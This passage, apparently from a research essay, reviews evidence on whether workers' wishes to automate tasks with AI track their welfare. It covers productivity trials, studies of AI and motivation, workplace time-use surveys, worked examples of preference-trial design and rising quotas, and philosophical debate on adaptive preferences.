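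Starting with AI also made participants' beliefs less accurate. They were less likely to agree that working alone was faster, although on easy tasks it generally was. This counts against the idea that people's wishes become better informed once they have tried a system. But the participants had only a few minutes' experience and chose again straight away, so they may have just carried on with what they were doing. They could learn more from a month of use than they did from two tasks.

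*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen software developers did 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on projects they had worked on for about five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

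Participants could generally tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without. Their mistake was specifically in overestimating how much time AI would save. Economists and machine-learning researchers overestimated this even more, predicting savings of nearly 40%.

After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, the AI code editor most of them had used during it. They may not have realised that it slowed them down, or they may have liked working that way. One said that tasks done with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. If AI reduced the developers' effort, as it did for the participants in Yu and colleagues' second study, they could have been right to keep the tool even if they were wrong about the time. Becker and colleagues measured time, so their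 trial can't show whether AI reduced effort.

The slowdown result is now out of date because it concerns the tools of February to June 2025. METR (2026) described a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less. The uncertainty ranges, from 38% less to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, both include no effect.

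METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the developers who expected most from AI were hard to recruit. More developers than before said they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks for which the coin flip ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. METR considers the new estimates unreliable, but The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* overstated the problem by reporting that developers refused to take part and METR could not repeat the study.

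Developers who turn down paid work to avoid working without AI clearly want to use AI very much. Their refusal is stronger evidence of that wish than a 5 on a survey, but it is harder to interpret as evidence of a benefit. One developer compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. AI may have made this developer's work better, or it may have made ordinary programming feel worse than it used to. The developer would probably say the same thing in either case.

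### Does AI reduce motivation, or does solo work suffer by contrast?

The same uncertainty affects the best-known experiments on AI and motivation. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 people. According to *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025), some people did a first task with ChatGPT and a second without it, while others did both alone. The tasks were ordinary office writing, such as an email or a subordinate's performance review.

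AI improved people's work on the first task. For example, performance reviews were longer and more analytical, and emails were warmer. The improvement didn't carry over to the second task. When people went on to work alone, they felt more in control, but they were less intrinsically motivated and more bored. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, an article for managers by the same researchers, reports that on average, motivation fell by 11% and boredom rose by 20%. People who worked alone throughout stayed fairly steady, so tiredness can't explain the change.

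A fall in motivation from one task to the next could come about in several ways, so it doesn't by itself show that AI damages motivation. In this invented example, people who never use AI rate their motivation at 50 out of 100 on both tasks, and each of the other rows shows a fall of about 11%.

| | First task | Second task, alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI on either task | 50 | 50 |
| AI makes the first task more enjoyable, with no after-effect | 56 | 50 |
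| AI makes the first task more enjoyable, and the second feels dull by contrast | 53 | 47 |
| AI adds nothing to the first task and drains motivation for the second | 50 | 44.5 |

In the second row, AI only helped. In the third, people's gain on one task equalled their loss on the other. Only the last row shows a net harm, yet the 11% figure is the same in every row. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the two groups' levels of motivation on each task, not just how much each group changed.

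If AI itself lowers motivation, giving people more of the AI they want could leave them steadily worse off. If the loss comes from the contrast between working with AI and working without it, it affects the work that remains manual. An employer could reduce this loss by having people switch less often between the two kinds of work, and it might fade as they get used to the arrangement.

Wu and colleagues mention the sharp contrast people notice when the AI is gone, and one of their results supports this as an explanation for lower motivation. They also suggest that AI reduces motivation partly by making people feel less in control of their work. But when people returned to working alone, their sense of control came back and their motivation still fell. If a lack of control had been the main cause, motivation should have recovered too. Feeling in control is close to the need for autonomy,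 and here it evidently wasn't enough to make a task interesting.

In the first experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people worked through 12 fraction problems with or without AI and then did three more alone. The AI group skipped 20% of these final problems and the other group skipped 11%, although nobody lost money for a wrong answer. However, the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems. Anyone with an AI could pass that test, so the AI group may have kept more people who were weak at fractions.

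They fixed this in a second experiment by testing everyone beforehand. The AI group then skipped 10% of the final problems and the others skipped 7%. That gap could easily be chance, so it is unclear whether AI left people less willing to try. The AI group also solved fewer of the final problems (71% against 77%), and this gap was less likely to be chance. So AI seems to have left people somewhat worse at working alone than if they had never had it, which means the second row of the table can't fully explain these experiments.

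Most of the damage was among the 61% who said they had used AI mainly to get answers. They skipped 13% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints or explanations skipped 5%. The damage seems to come more from how people used AI than from AI itself. But people chose how to use it, and those who mainly asked for answers may have cared less about fractions to begin with, even though the groups did about equally well on the test beforehand. The researchers also took the AI away without warning, and some people may have skipped problems out of annoyance.

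Another way to separate harm from contrast is to ask how people feel about the AI-assisted work itself. If solo work suffers only by contrast, work with AI should be at least as enjoyable as solo work. The evidence depends on the kind of work. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports three experiments with 651 people in the United States and Britain. Participants reported lower intrinsic motivation for creative work they had done with AI than for work they had done alone. They also felt less positive about it, saw less of themselves in it and reported more guilt and shame. Contrast with easier work can't explain this, because the AI-assisted work was itself less motivating.

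Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite among undergraduates studying an unfamiliar topic and writing an essay about it. Students randomly given access to AI enjoyed the learning more and did better on a test taken without AI, and part of the gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them.

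These results don't conflict much. People often do creative work partly to express themselves, and an AI can interfere with that, whereas few students are attached to the early stages of an essay on a subject they know nothing about. Contrast seems to be the better explanation for routine office writing, while a loss of motivation in the work itself seems to be the better explanation for creative work. This is another reason to trust the artists and editors who told Shao and colleagues they wanted to keep creating content.

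### Approving the work or doing part of it

How much people enjoy working with AI could also depend on which parts of the task they keep. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI one day and another with ChatGPT the next. For the second story, they randomly assigned each student one of three ways to divide the work.

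| Design | Ideas and outline | Drafting and editing |
|---|---|---|
| Human Confirmation | AI, with the student approving or rejecting | AI, with the student approving or rejecting |
| Human Creativity | Student alone | AI, with the student approving or rejecting |
| Copilot | Student and AI together | Student and AI together |

All three took about the same time. Students who only approved the AI's work were less satisfied than the others with both the writing process and the AI. In essays they wrote afterwards, they expressed less pride in the story and less sense of partnership with the AI. One student felt "super removed from the content of the story". This is consistent with the IKEA effect, since these students had made very little of what they handed in.

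The statistical evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. The clearest decline was among students who only approved, whose ratings of how far the process let them achieve what they wanted fell from 5.10 to 4.31 on a seven-point scale. But this compares the second day with the first, when everyone wrote without AI, so practice, boredom or novelty could have contributed. Comparing how ratings changed across the three groups is more reliable, and those differences pointed the same way but were not distinguishable from zero. The lower satisfaction on the second day is therefore suggestive, but the evidence is too weak to estimate its size.

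The students also used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now several generations old. Hosanagar and Ahn argue that better models will affect the quality of the stories more than students' satisfaction, because people will still want to exercise judgement and feel that the work is theirs. That's plausible, but students complained that the AI's stories were "generic" and "flat", and raters found the stories in the approval-only group worse overall than those in the Copilot group. Some students may have been unhappy because they were putting their name to a bad story. A model that wrote good stories would remove that reason, but students might still feel that they had nothing to do with the work.

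The approval-only design was deliberately strict, and students couldn't suggest ideas at any stage. Few people would choose to write a story that way, but it resembles what the main automation surveys ask people to imagine, an AI that does the whole task. Someone who gives "writing stories" a 2 might have given either of the other designs a 4, even though all three would have taken them about the same time. The distinction probably matters much less for scheduling appointments. Hosanagar and Ahn think approving the AI's work may suit routine tasks that people get no satisfaction from doing.

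Another question is how much effort people still want to put into professional work when they have AI. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) asked 219 professional and student artists to illustrate two passages from novels, with up to 150 minutes for each and prizes of up to 10,000 yuan for the best. Everyone made the first picture without AI. For the second, the researchers offered an image generator to 168 artists chosen at random, and 79% of them used it. Experts later rated snapshots of the work in progress, without knowing who had used AI.

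Artists using AI reached a quality of 53 out of 100 within 15 minutes, a level that took them an hour without it. After that, extra work improved the picture much less. On average, access to AI led artists to stop 24 minutes earlier, and their finished pictures were about as good as those made without it (0.15 standard deviations better, which could be chance). Chen, Gong and colleagues describe this as worse motivation, and they stress that 36% of the artists produced a worse picture with AI than without. Some of these artists would have drawn a worse second picture even without AI.

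The researchers inferred motivation from when artists stopped working and reported nothing about how they felt, so "motivation" is a misleading word for what the experiment measured. Their analysis even suggests that artists cared about quality as much with AI as without it. In both cases, artists were more likely to stop when the last 15 minutes had improved the picture less, and this relationship was equally strong. Artists using AI applied the same rule but reached the stopping point sooner because the AI had already done what used to take an hour.

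An artist who finished 24 minutes early may have lost the most absorbing part of the job, or may have been glad to go home. Artists in this experiment kept the time they saved, but the owner of a studio that pays by the picture might expect them to use it to make more pictures. The experiment also can't show whether artists who stopped early for a year would stop improving, or whether they would mind.

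Asking people at the end of a session whether they were satisfied wouldn't be enough. In the small study by Ma and colleagues, professionals who trusted the AI agent more were more satisfied and found the work less taxing, but their results were no better. Many of the analyses contained a basic error that made the results look far more accurate than they were, so a satisfied user may face problems later when a colleague finds the mistake.

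### The missing experiment

None of these experiments shows whether people do better when AI takes over the tasks they most want it to take over. Yu and colleagues asked one sample how they wanted to do each task, but randomly assigned the method to a different sample. Becker and colleagues came closer, because each developer forecast how long every task would take with and without AI before the task was randomly assigned to one of the two conditions. But expecting AI to save time on a task isn't the same as wanting to use it, and hours of work don't measure welfare.

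A direct test would grant or refuse such wishes at random and follow people for months. With two kinds of wish and two outcomes there are four groups, and the quantity of interest is

$$T = (W_{\text{AI}} - W_{\text{none}}) - (U_{\text{AI}} - U_{\text{none}})$$

where $W$ is the average welfare of people who wanted a task automated and $U$ that of people who didn't, with and without the AI. If $T$ is positive, automation helps the people who want it more than the people who don't, so wishes track welfare. If $T$ is zero, AI might still help everyone, but their wishes would be no guide to whom it helps most.

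Medical researchers face much the same problem when patients care which treatment they get. A depressed patient who hopes for counselling and gets tablets may drop out of a trial, as METR's developers did, or may stay and do worse out of disappointment. Several kinds of preference trial address this. The simplest asks all patients what they would prefer but randomises them regardless, which produces all four combinations of preference and treatment. Another gives patients with a strong preference the treatment they want and randomises only those who don't mind. This keeps people in the trial, but nobody with a strong preference is denied it, so the trial can't show whether strong preferences are worth following.

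A third design randomly divides patients into two halves. Patients in one half choose their treatment, and those in the other get one at random. Researchers can then work out how people fare when they don't get the treatment they want, even though everyone in the first half gets their choice.

Imagine that an employer tries this with the chatbot for payslip questions and asks the clerks six months later to rate their lives from 0 to 10. In the half that chooses, 60% of clerks take the chatbot and average 7.0, and the other 40% decline it and average 6.5. In the lottery half, clerks with the chatbot average 6.6 and clerks without it 6.2. Because the halves are random, about 60% of the clerks in each lottery group would have chosen the chatbot. The clerks who got it without wanting it must therefore average

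$$\frac{6.6 - 0.6 \times 7.0}{0.4} = 6.0$$

and those who wanted it and went without must average

$$\frac{6.2 - 0.4 \times 6.5}{0.6} = 6.0$$

| | With the chatbot | Without it | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks who want it | 7.0 | 6.0 | +1.0 |
| Clerks who don't | 6.0 | 6.5 | −0.5 |

From the lottery alone, the employer would have seen an average gain of 0.4 and might have given every clerk the chatbot. The full design shows that this would harm two clerks in five, and that the employer could correctly identify those clerks from their wishes.

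The calculation assumes that being allowed to choose doesn't itself affect ratings. It may well do so, since people often like having a say. If it raised everyone's rating by 0.1, whatever they picked, the corrected effects would be about +0.83 and −0.25, and $T$ would shrink from 1.5 to 1.08. A small benefit from choosing can therefore look like a large benefit from getting the right thing. Researchers can guard against this by also asking the clerks in the lottery half what they would have chosen, and comparing the four groups within that half directly.

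The effect of disappointment is harder to remove. Clerks who wanted the chatbot and lost the lottery may be unhappy about losing, which would exaggerate the benefit of getting the chatbot. This is one reason to measure for months, because people usually get over such setbacks faster than they expect. But METR suggests shorter and more intensive experiments to get developers to follow the rules, and a short experiment would measure people when their disappointment is strongest.

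The trial would also have to be large. Researchers would need about 3,100 people, split into equal groups and measured once each, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a value of $T$ of 0.2 standard deviations. That is four times as many as they would need for an average effect of the same size, and more than fifty times as many as in METR's second trial. Measuring people before and after would reduce the number. Randomising tasks within each person's job would too, but a clerk who loses one task and keeps another can't rate their life separately for each, so researchers would have to rely on how people felt during particular hours.

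The employer would also have to promise how the freed time will be used. Otherwise the trial would partly measure how each manager decided to fill it. It would be better to start with tasks that people still do themselves, because taking AI away from someone who relies on it shows how they cope with losing it, not how they would have fared without ever having it. Researchers could promise people who lose the lottery that they can have the AI after six months if they still want it. More people would probably sign up on those terms, and some who first asked for the AI might have changed their minds by then.

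## What happens in workplaces after AI arrives

Workers who want a task automated often hope to use the time AI frees for something else, usually more valuable work. Outside trials, few employers promise anything about that time. Whether workers can use it as they hoped depends on what they, their colleagues and their employer do once the task takes less time.

### A company where people chose to do more

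*AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026) describes a US technology company with about 200 employees. Ranganathan and Ye observed employees two days a week from April to December 2025, followed the company's internal messages, and held more than 40 long interviews with staff in engineering, product, design, research and operations. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them.

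Employees worked faster, took on more kinds of tasks and spread their work over more of the day, often without being asked. Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. People attempted jobs they would once have postponed or left to someone else. Some of the extra work fell on engineers, who had to check and finish code that colleagues had started with AI.

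Breaks shrank too, because typing a line to a chatbot hardly felt like work and people did it over lunch, in meetings or while a file loaded. Some noticed only later that their breaks no longer left them rested. People also kept more tasks going at once, for example by writing code while an AI wrote another version of it. As fast work became normal, they felt more pressure to keep up and relied on AI more. One engineer had expected to save time and work less, but concluded, "You just work the same amount or even more."

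If people's choices are good evidence of their welfare, employees who volunteer for extra work should be better off for it. These employees' own accounts were mixed. Ye told Laura Counts in a University of California interview that people spoke of momentum and new abilities when describing moments of working with AI. When they looked back on their work as a whole, some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. Experience sampling might therefore have produced better ratings than a question about the past month. The choices were also very small. Someone who sends a prompt at lunch is deciding only about that lunch, and may never decide whether to give up lunch breaks.

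The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recognised the pattern and wrote that working on two or three projects at once with AI is productive but uses up most of a day's mental energy in an hour or two. However, people who find AI restful have less reason to write about it.

A close study of one firm can show that work sometimes expands without any order from above, and how that happens, but not how often it happens or how much of the expansion AI caused. Ranganathan and Ye had no comparison group, and the company might have become busier that year anyway. Their general conclusion that AI doesn't reduce work is much too strong for evidence from one employer.

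*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports a Microsoft experiment with more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms, in which some workers were randomly given Copilot, the company's AI assistant for office software. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a companion paper, explains that the firms agreed to keep the random assignment in place for six months and that workers were free to ignore the tool. Workers with Copilot finished some core tasks faster and answered as many email conversations as their colleagues. But their time in meetings rose significantly at some firms and fell significantly at an equal number, so a study of only one firm could have found either result.

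### Where the saved time goes

The best evidence that workers keep some of the time AI saves them comes from South Korea. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed a representative sample of 5,512 workers in May and June 2025. About half had used generative AI for work, and 37.4% had used it in the past week. These recent users estimated how AI had changed the time they spent on each of their main tasks and the amount they produced. On average, their working time fell by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, although roughly half of them saved almost no time.

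Suh and Oh conclude that workers take the time AI saves them mainly as on-the-job leisure (breaks and idle time at work) rather than using it to produce more. They rely partly on a correlation of only 0.008 between the time people saved and the change in their output. But this correlation can't show how people divided their savings. If AI speeds up two clerks equally, one might produce the same amount as before and rest, while the other works the same hours and produces more. The clerk who saved more time then has less extra output, even though the other turned the whole benefit into output. If the data also include workers whom AI helps more than others, the correlation could easily end up near zero.

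The direct measure of leisure is more informative. Among users, the share of time at work spent on leisure grew by 1.3 percentage points. That accounts for less than half of the time they saved, unless they had been actively working for less than about two thirds of the day. They may have used some of the remainder to leave earlier. So the survey supports the claim that workers keep some of the saved time as leisure, but not that they keep most of it.

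Suh and Oh also asked which tasks gave people fulfilment or achievement. The share of time spent on such tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others. On average, about 70% of the time a user saved came from a single task, so the effect on their work depends heavily on whether they liked that task. People who saved more time reported a bigger improvement in job satisfaction, even when their output had changed by the same amount. On a scale from −5 to 5, someone who saved the average 3.8% of their time would report a change about 0.15 points better than someone who saved none. Relatively few workers clearly gained in both their time and the kind of work they did.

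These are workers' own estimates, and the experiments with chatbots and coding tools suggest that people overestimate how much time AI saves them. People who like AI may also rate it generously on both time saved and satisfaction.

Korean users seem to have rested slightly more, whereas Ranganathan and Ye saw people at the US company work through their breaks. This may be partly because of what the researchers counted. The Korean survey asked about people's main tasks, so a designer who saved an hour on drawings and then spent two hours trying to write code might have reported only the hour saved. The jobs probably differ too. Suh and Oh think many employees have a roughly fixed amount to produce, so they can rest when they finish early. A technology company, however, always has another feature to build. The survey is better evidence about typical workers, and the company study about workplaces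 where people use AI heavily and the work has no natural end.

Danish workers saved about as much time as Korean ones but say they used it differently. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 people in late 2024 and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots are useful, including accounting, teaching and customer support. Users saved 3% of their time on average, according to Fortune (2025). When Humlum and Vestergaard asked what people did with the time, 85% of users said they did other job tasks and about 30% said they spent longer on the same tasks. Fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. (The answers add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently give more than one.)

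Official records show no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours two years after the launch of ChatGPT. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%, which is about 45 minutes in a 37-hour week. Even people who used chatbots every day worked, on average, the same recorded hours for the same pay as comparable people who didn't. Some users moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to change the average.

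Some of the time went into work that AI had created. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported new work because of chatbots, mostly from monitoring and responding to students' use of AI. A survey asking those teachers what they wanted automated couldn't have predicted this, because their students were the ones who wanted the automation.

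Recorded hours don't show prompts that someone sends over lunch, so the Danish records are compatible with the US company study. They are harder to reconcile with *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025), which used diaries of how Americans spent their time between 2004 and 2023. It found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. Emory Business' *Artificial intelligence and the extended workday* (2025) puts the difference at 3.5 hours a week for someone who moves into a highly exposed job.

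That would be a large effect, but people who change jobs often change their pay and responsibilities too. Exposure also describes an occupation rather than a particular person's use of AI, and the diaries cover only about a year after ChatGPT's release. Jiang and colleagues found longer hours especially where workers had little bargaining power, which might explain part of the contrast with Denmark.

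Averages may also hide the workers for whom the question matters most. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, report on a survey of 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026. More than half of the workers surveyed did not use AI regularly, but 9% said it saved them eight hours or more a week, and this group accounted for over half of all the hours saved. An employee who saves an hour and a half a week can spend the extra 18 minutes a day on coffee without anyone noticing, but a whole working day is much harder to hide from a manager, who could fill it with more work.

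### Whether workers are better off

AI might benefit workers even if it doesn't save them time, by making their work easier or more interesting. Several surveys compare the well-being of workers with more and less AI in their jobs, and most of the differences are small.

The Star's *It's still 'too soon' to say how AI will affect jobs* (2025) describes research by Stella and colleagues, who used German surveys that followed workers from 2000 to 2020. They linked AI to modest improvements in physical health, particularly among people without a university degree, probably because some exposed jobs became less physically demanding. The data end two years before ChatGPT, so they cover an older kind of automation and don't show what happens when people delegate their emails and reports to AI.

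*AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) analysed a representative 2023 survey of 5,742 employees in Finland, about 9% of whom worked with AI themselves. On a five-point scale, these AI users were 0.13 points more satisfied with their jobs than people whose workplaces had no AI. But people who didn't use the AI at their workplace were also 0.10 points more satisfied, so most of the difference probably comes from the kind of workplace that adopts AI. After the researchers accounted for occupation, education, health and other differences, the gap for users fell to 0.05 points, which could easily be chance.

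Work engagement, which includes enthusiasm and vigor, did remain higher among AI users. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations for users in general and 0.36 for those who said AI was definitely an essential part of their work, a group of only 99 people. Enthusiastic people may be quicker to take up AI. But if AI does make people more engaged, that would fit the findings from the US company, where people enjoyed working with AI and ended up doing more. Higher engagement without higher satisfaction also resembles the earlier contrast between flow and happiness at work.

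*Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* reports that US adults who used AI for more kinds of work task in 2026 were slightly more satisfied with their lives. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of tasks was associated with 0.11 standard deviations more life satisfaction, after adjusting for income, occupation and other factors. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a survey of more than 8,000 employees in 27 European countries, reports a weak link in the opposite direction. But its measure of exposure includes software that allocates work and tracks employees, which workers rarely choose. Neither survey shows that AI caused the difference.

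Well-being surveys can also overlook what people lose. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) points out that developers may avoid stress and still lose agency, fulfilment or a sense of connection to their work. An employer who monitored only stress would miss these losses.

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a widely cited paper that an MIT doctoral student posted in 2024, is not evidence either way about whether AI makes work less enjoyable. It reported that AI greatly increased discoveries at a materials-science laboratory but, as Futurism's *More than just embarrassing* recounts, made the scientists less happy. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT states that it has no confidence in the "provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asks for the paper's withdrawal. People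 still sometimes cite the paper as proof that AI takes away the enjoyable part of a job, which may be true of some jobs.

### When everyone gets their wish

In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan described an earlier case of labour-saving technology that saved less labour than people expected. She argued that household appliances made many chores less exhausting but left American housewives with about as much to do. Families with a washing machine changed their clothes more often and did laundry at home that they had once sent out. Husbands and children had often helped with the occasional carpet beating, but the weekly vacuuming that replaced it mostly fell to one person. Much of the benefit came as higher standards of cleanliness instead of free time, and it often went to people other than the one doing the work.

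An employer can deliberately raise the standard. Suppose everyone on a team has the same job, and automating one task saves a worker 5 hours a week. If everyone automates it, the employer notices and raises each worker's weekly quota by 6 hours' worth of work. The table shows how many hours a worker gains or loses compared with when nobody automates.

| | Nobody else automates | Everyone else automates |
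|---|---|---|
| This worker automates | +5 | −1 |
| This worker refuses | 0 | −6 |

Each worker is 5 hours better off automating, whatever the others do, so each has good reason to rate the task a 5, and none of them has mispredicted anything. But if the employer grants all their wishes, everyone ends up an hour worse off than before. A worker who refuses alone loses 6 hours, because they get the higher quota without the time saving.

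The harm can begin long before everyone has automated. Suppose the quota rises in proportion to the share of workers who automate, $p$. Those who automate gain $5 - 6p$ hours and the others lose $6p$, so the average change is

$$p(5 - 6p) + (1 - p)(-6p) = -p$$

In a team of 100, the first person to automate gains almost 5 hours and adds less than four minutes to each person's week. Nobody would notice four minutes, but across the team they add up to 6 hours, so the team as a whole loses an hour. The same happens with every further person who automates.

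Surveys of individuals miss this because they ask each worker about a change to their own job, and workers assume that everything else stays the same. Their answers reflect the difference between the two rows of the table, which is always 5 hours. The harm appears only when the workplace moves from nobody automating to everyone automating, which no single worker can bring about or prevent. Adding up the answers doesn't help, since a hundred ratings of 5 still describe a hundred separate changes. Asking again afterwards wouldn't help either. Each worker would say they couldn't manage without the AI, and they would be right, because they would lose another 5 hours if they alone gave it up.

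A randomised trial could miss the harm too. If the employer gives the AI to a random half of the team, those who get it gain 2 hours and the others lose 3. Comparing the two halves would show a benefit of 5 hours, although the team is worse off on average. To detect the loss, researchers would have to randomise whole teams or workplaces, each with its own quota, and compare those with the AI to those without. Microsoft's comparison of Copilot users with their colleagues would not reveal a rise in expectations that affected both groups equally.

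The result in this example depends on how much the quota rises. If it rose by only 3 hours, universal automation would save everyone 2 hours. Hours are also an incomplete measure of welfare, since workers might welcome the higher quota if it came with higher pay. How far quotas rise and what workers get in return depend partly on their power to bargain over how the employer uses AI.

It isn't clear how common such increases are. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) reports a poll of 1,068 full-time workers in which 46% of AI users said they were expected to handle more after they started using it. Hubstaff, which sells employee time-tracking software, paid for the poll. The figure doesn't show whether the extra work took more time than the AI saved. At the US technology company, expectations rose without a formal quota because people could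 see how much their colleagues were doing.

Workers are probably most at risk of losing the time AI saves them when managers can easily count their work. If AI doubles the number of pay corrections a clerk can process in an hour, a manager can see this and raise the target. If it helps the same clerk prepare for a difficult conversation with a colleague, the manager may never know how much time it saved, and the clerk can keep it. The tasks workers most want automated are mostly clerical, so workers may be least likely to keep the time they save on them.

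## Preferences shaped by limited options and by automation itself

A clerk whose targets have gone up every time automation saved an hour may eventually stop wishing for free time. A survey would then find no such wish, and an employer who followed the survey would have no reason to offer free time. The clerk has an adaptive preference, meaning that they stopped wanting free time because they stopped expecting it, not because they mispredicted how it would feel or imagined the wrong system. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with such preferences.

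### Sour grapes

Elster's 1982 essay *Sour grapes* begins with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. If satisfying wants is all that matters, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't harm him, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he believed he couldn't have them, so Elster concludes that the fox's preferences can hardly justify who gets the grapes.

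On this account, wanting what one can't get is hard to live with, and people relieve the strain by coming to value it less. Elster describes this as a causal process that takes place "behind my back". He contrasts it with character planning, in which people notice their frustration and deliberately change what they want, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Someone who misses a promotion might decide that the top job isn't worth having, which is sour grapes, or build a life around the free time that a less prestigious job allows, which is character planning. Someone who explains the setback by saying that the bosses fear their talent has changed a belief about the situation, and may still want the job. Adaptation also tends to overshoot, so people can end up wanting less than they could get.

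Elster faults adaptive preferences for lacking autonomy, meaning roughly that the wants are not the person's own. Self-determination theorists measure a different kind of autonomy. A contented worker may feel free and still have wants that Elster would call non-autonomous.

Elster admits that he can't define an autonomous want. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) argues that this leaves Elster unable to say why sour grapes is worse than character planning. Both processes have causes, so that can't be the difference. The fault can't be that sour grapes is unconscious, because hunger and sleepiness also arise without anyone planning them. Perhaps character planners are more autonomous because they follow a higher-order want, a want about what to want. Colburn counters with Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want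 to wash the dishes, but she wishes she had no disobedient wants. Suppressing her reluctance would hardly make her more autonomous.

Colburn's own answer is that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that the person can't be aware of what explains them. The fox could hardly go on despising the grapes once he saw that he despised them for being too high up. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn's argument doesn't show that anything is wrong with preferences formed this way. Enoch suggests that people may form adaptive preferences for the wrong kind of reasons. This seems right about many workplace cases. If nobody will offer a typist a better job, she has a good reason to stop applying for one, but no reason to think better jobs are overrated.

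### People who learn to want little

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen worries more about the hardship a preference can hide than about how the preference arose. People who have been poor or dominated for a long time often learn to enjoy small comforts and to wish only for what seems possible. In 1944, the year after a famine in Bengal, a health survey near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but about 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region.

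Sen concludes that neither contentment nor desire is a good measure of how well such people are doing. He recommends looking at their capabilities, or what they are actually able to do and be. He doesn't accuse the widows of irrationality. The mistake would be an official's, if the official read the survey and sent the doctors to the widowers. (Strictly, the widows were reporting a judgement about their health and not a preference. But someone who thinks constant tiredness is normal is unlikely to ask for treatment.)

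The philosopher Martha Nussbaum agrees that adapted desires are a poor measure, but thinks critics need a standard for telling harmful adaptation from harmless adaptation. Children who want to fly like birds, for example, give up the idea and are probably better off for it. Nussbaum's standard is a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play, practical reason (being able to form and pursue one's own idea of a good life) and affiliation with other people. The list also includes being able to use practical reason at work and to have relationships of mutual recognition with other workers. On this view, a preference is suspect if it leads someone to accept life without one of these capabilities.

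Nussbaum's list therefore applies regardless of how a preference formed, so she avoids Elster's difficulty in defining autonomy. But critics can call her list elitist, as they do objective list theories of welfare. Her main reply is that people need the opportunity but may decline to use it, as when someone with plenty of food chooses to fast.

### In defence of adapting

Bruckner has also argued more broadly that many adaptive preferences are rational. People grow fond of the food they were brought up on and of careers that happened to be open to them. Someone who gives up hope of playing the piano professionally and comes to love teaching it has adapted to a limited set of options, and it would be odd to tell them that their love of teaching doesn't count. If preferences normally give people a reason to act, critics who dismiss adaptive preferences have to explain why these don't. Bruckner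 separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones by asking whether the person endorses them on reflection.

This is a strong reply to anyone who objects to adaptation itself. It is weaker for people whose standards have adapted too, since someone who has learned to expect little may reflect carefully and still endorse expecting little. Requiring reflection with full information about every alternative would avoid this problem, but Bruckner thinks that would demand too much, and few people could meet the requirement for any of their preferences.

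Dorsey's *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) objects more radically that the focus on adaptation is itself a mistake. Suppose two women both prefer to eat too little so that their husbands can eat more. One adapted to a scarcity of food, and the other got the preference from a book. If the preference is bad for the first woman, it is surely just as bad for the second, so adaptation doesn't seem to explain what is wrong with it.

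That may well be right about what makes a preference good or bad for someone. But history still matters when a researcher uses preferences as evidence. The fox would have called the grapes sour whether or not they were, so his opinion reveals nothing about the grapes. Suppose a new tool would help half of a company's clerks and harm the other half, and 80% of the clerks in each half judge their own case correctly. If a clerk refuses the tool, there is an 80% chance that it would have harmed them. Now suppose half the clerks in each group have adapted to their work and would refuse any tool at all. Refusals then come from 90% of the clerks whom the tool would harm and 60% of those whom it would help, so the chance that a refusal is correct falls to

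$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.6} = 0.6$$

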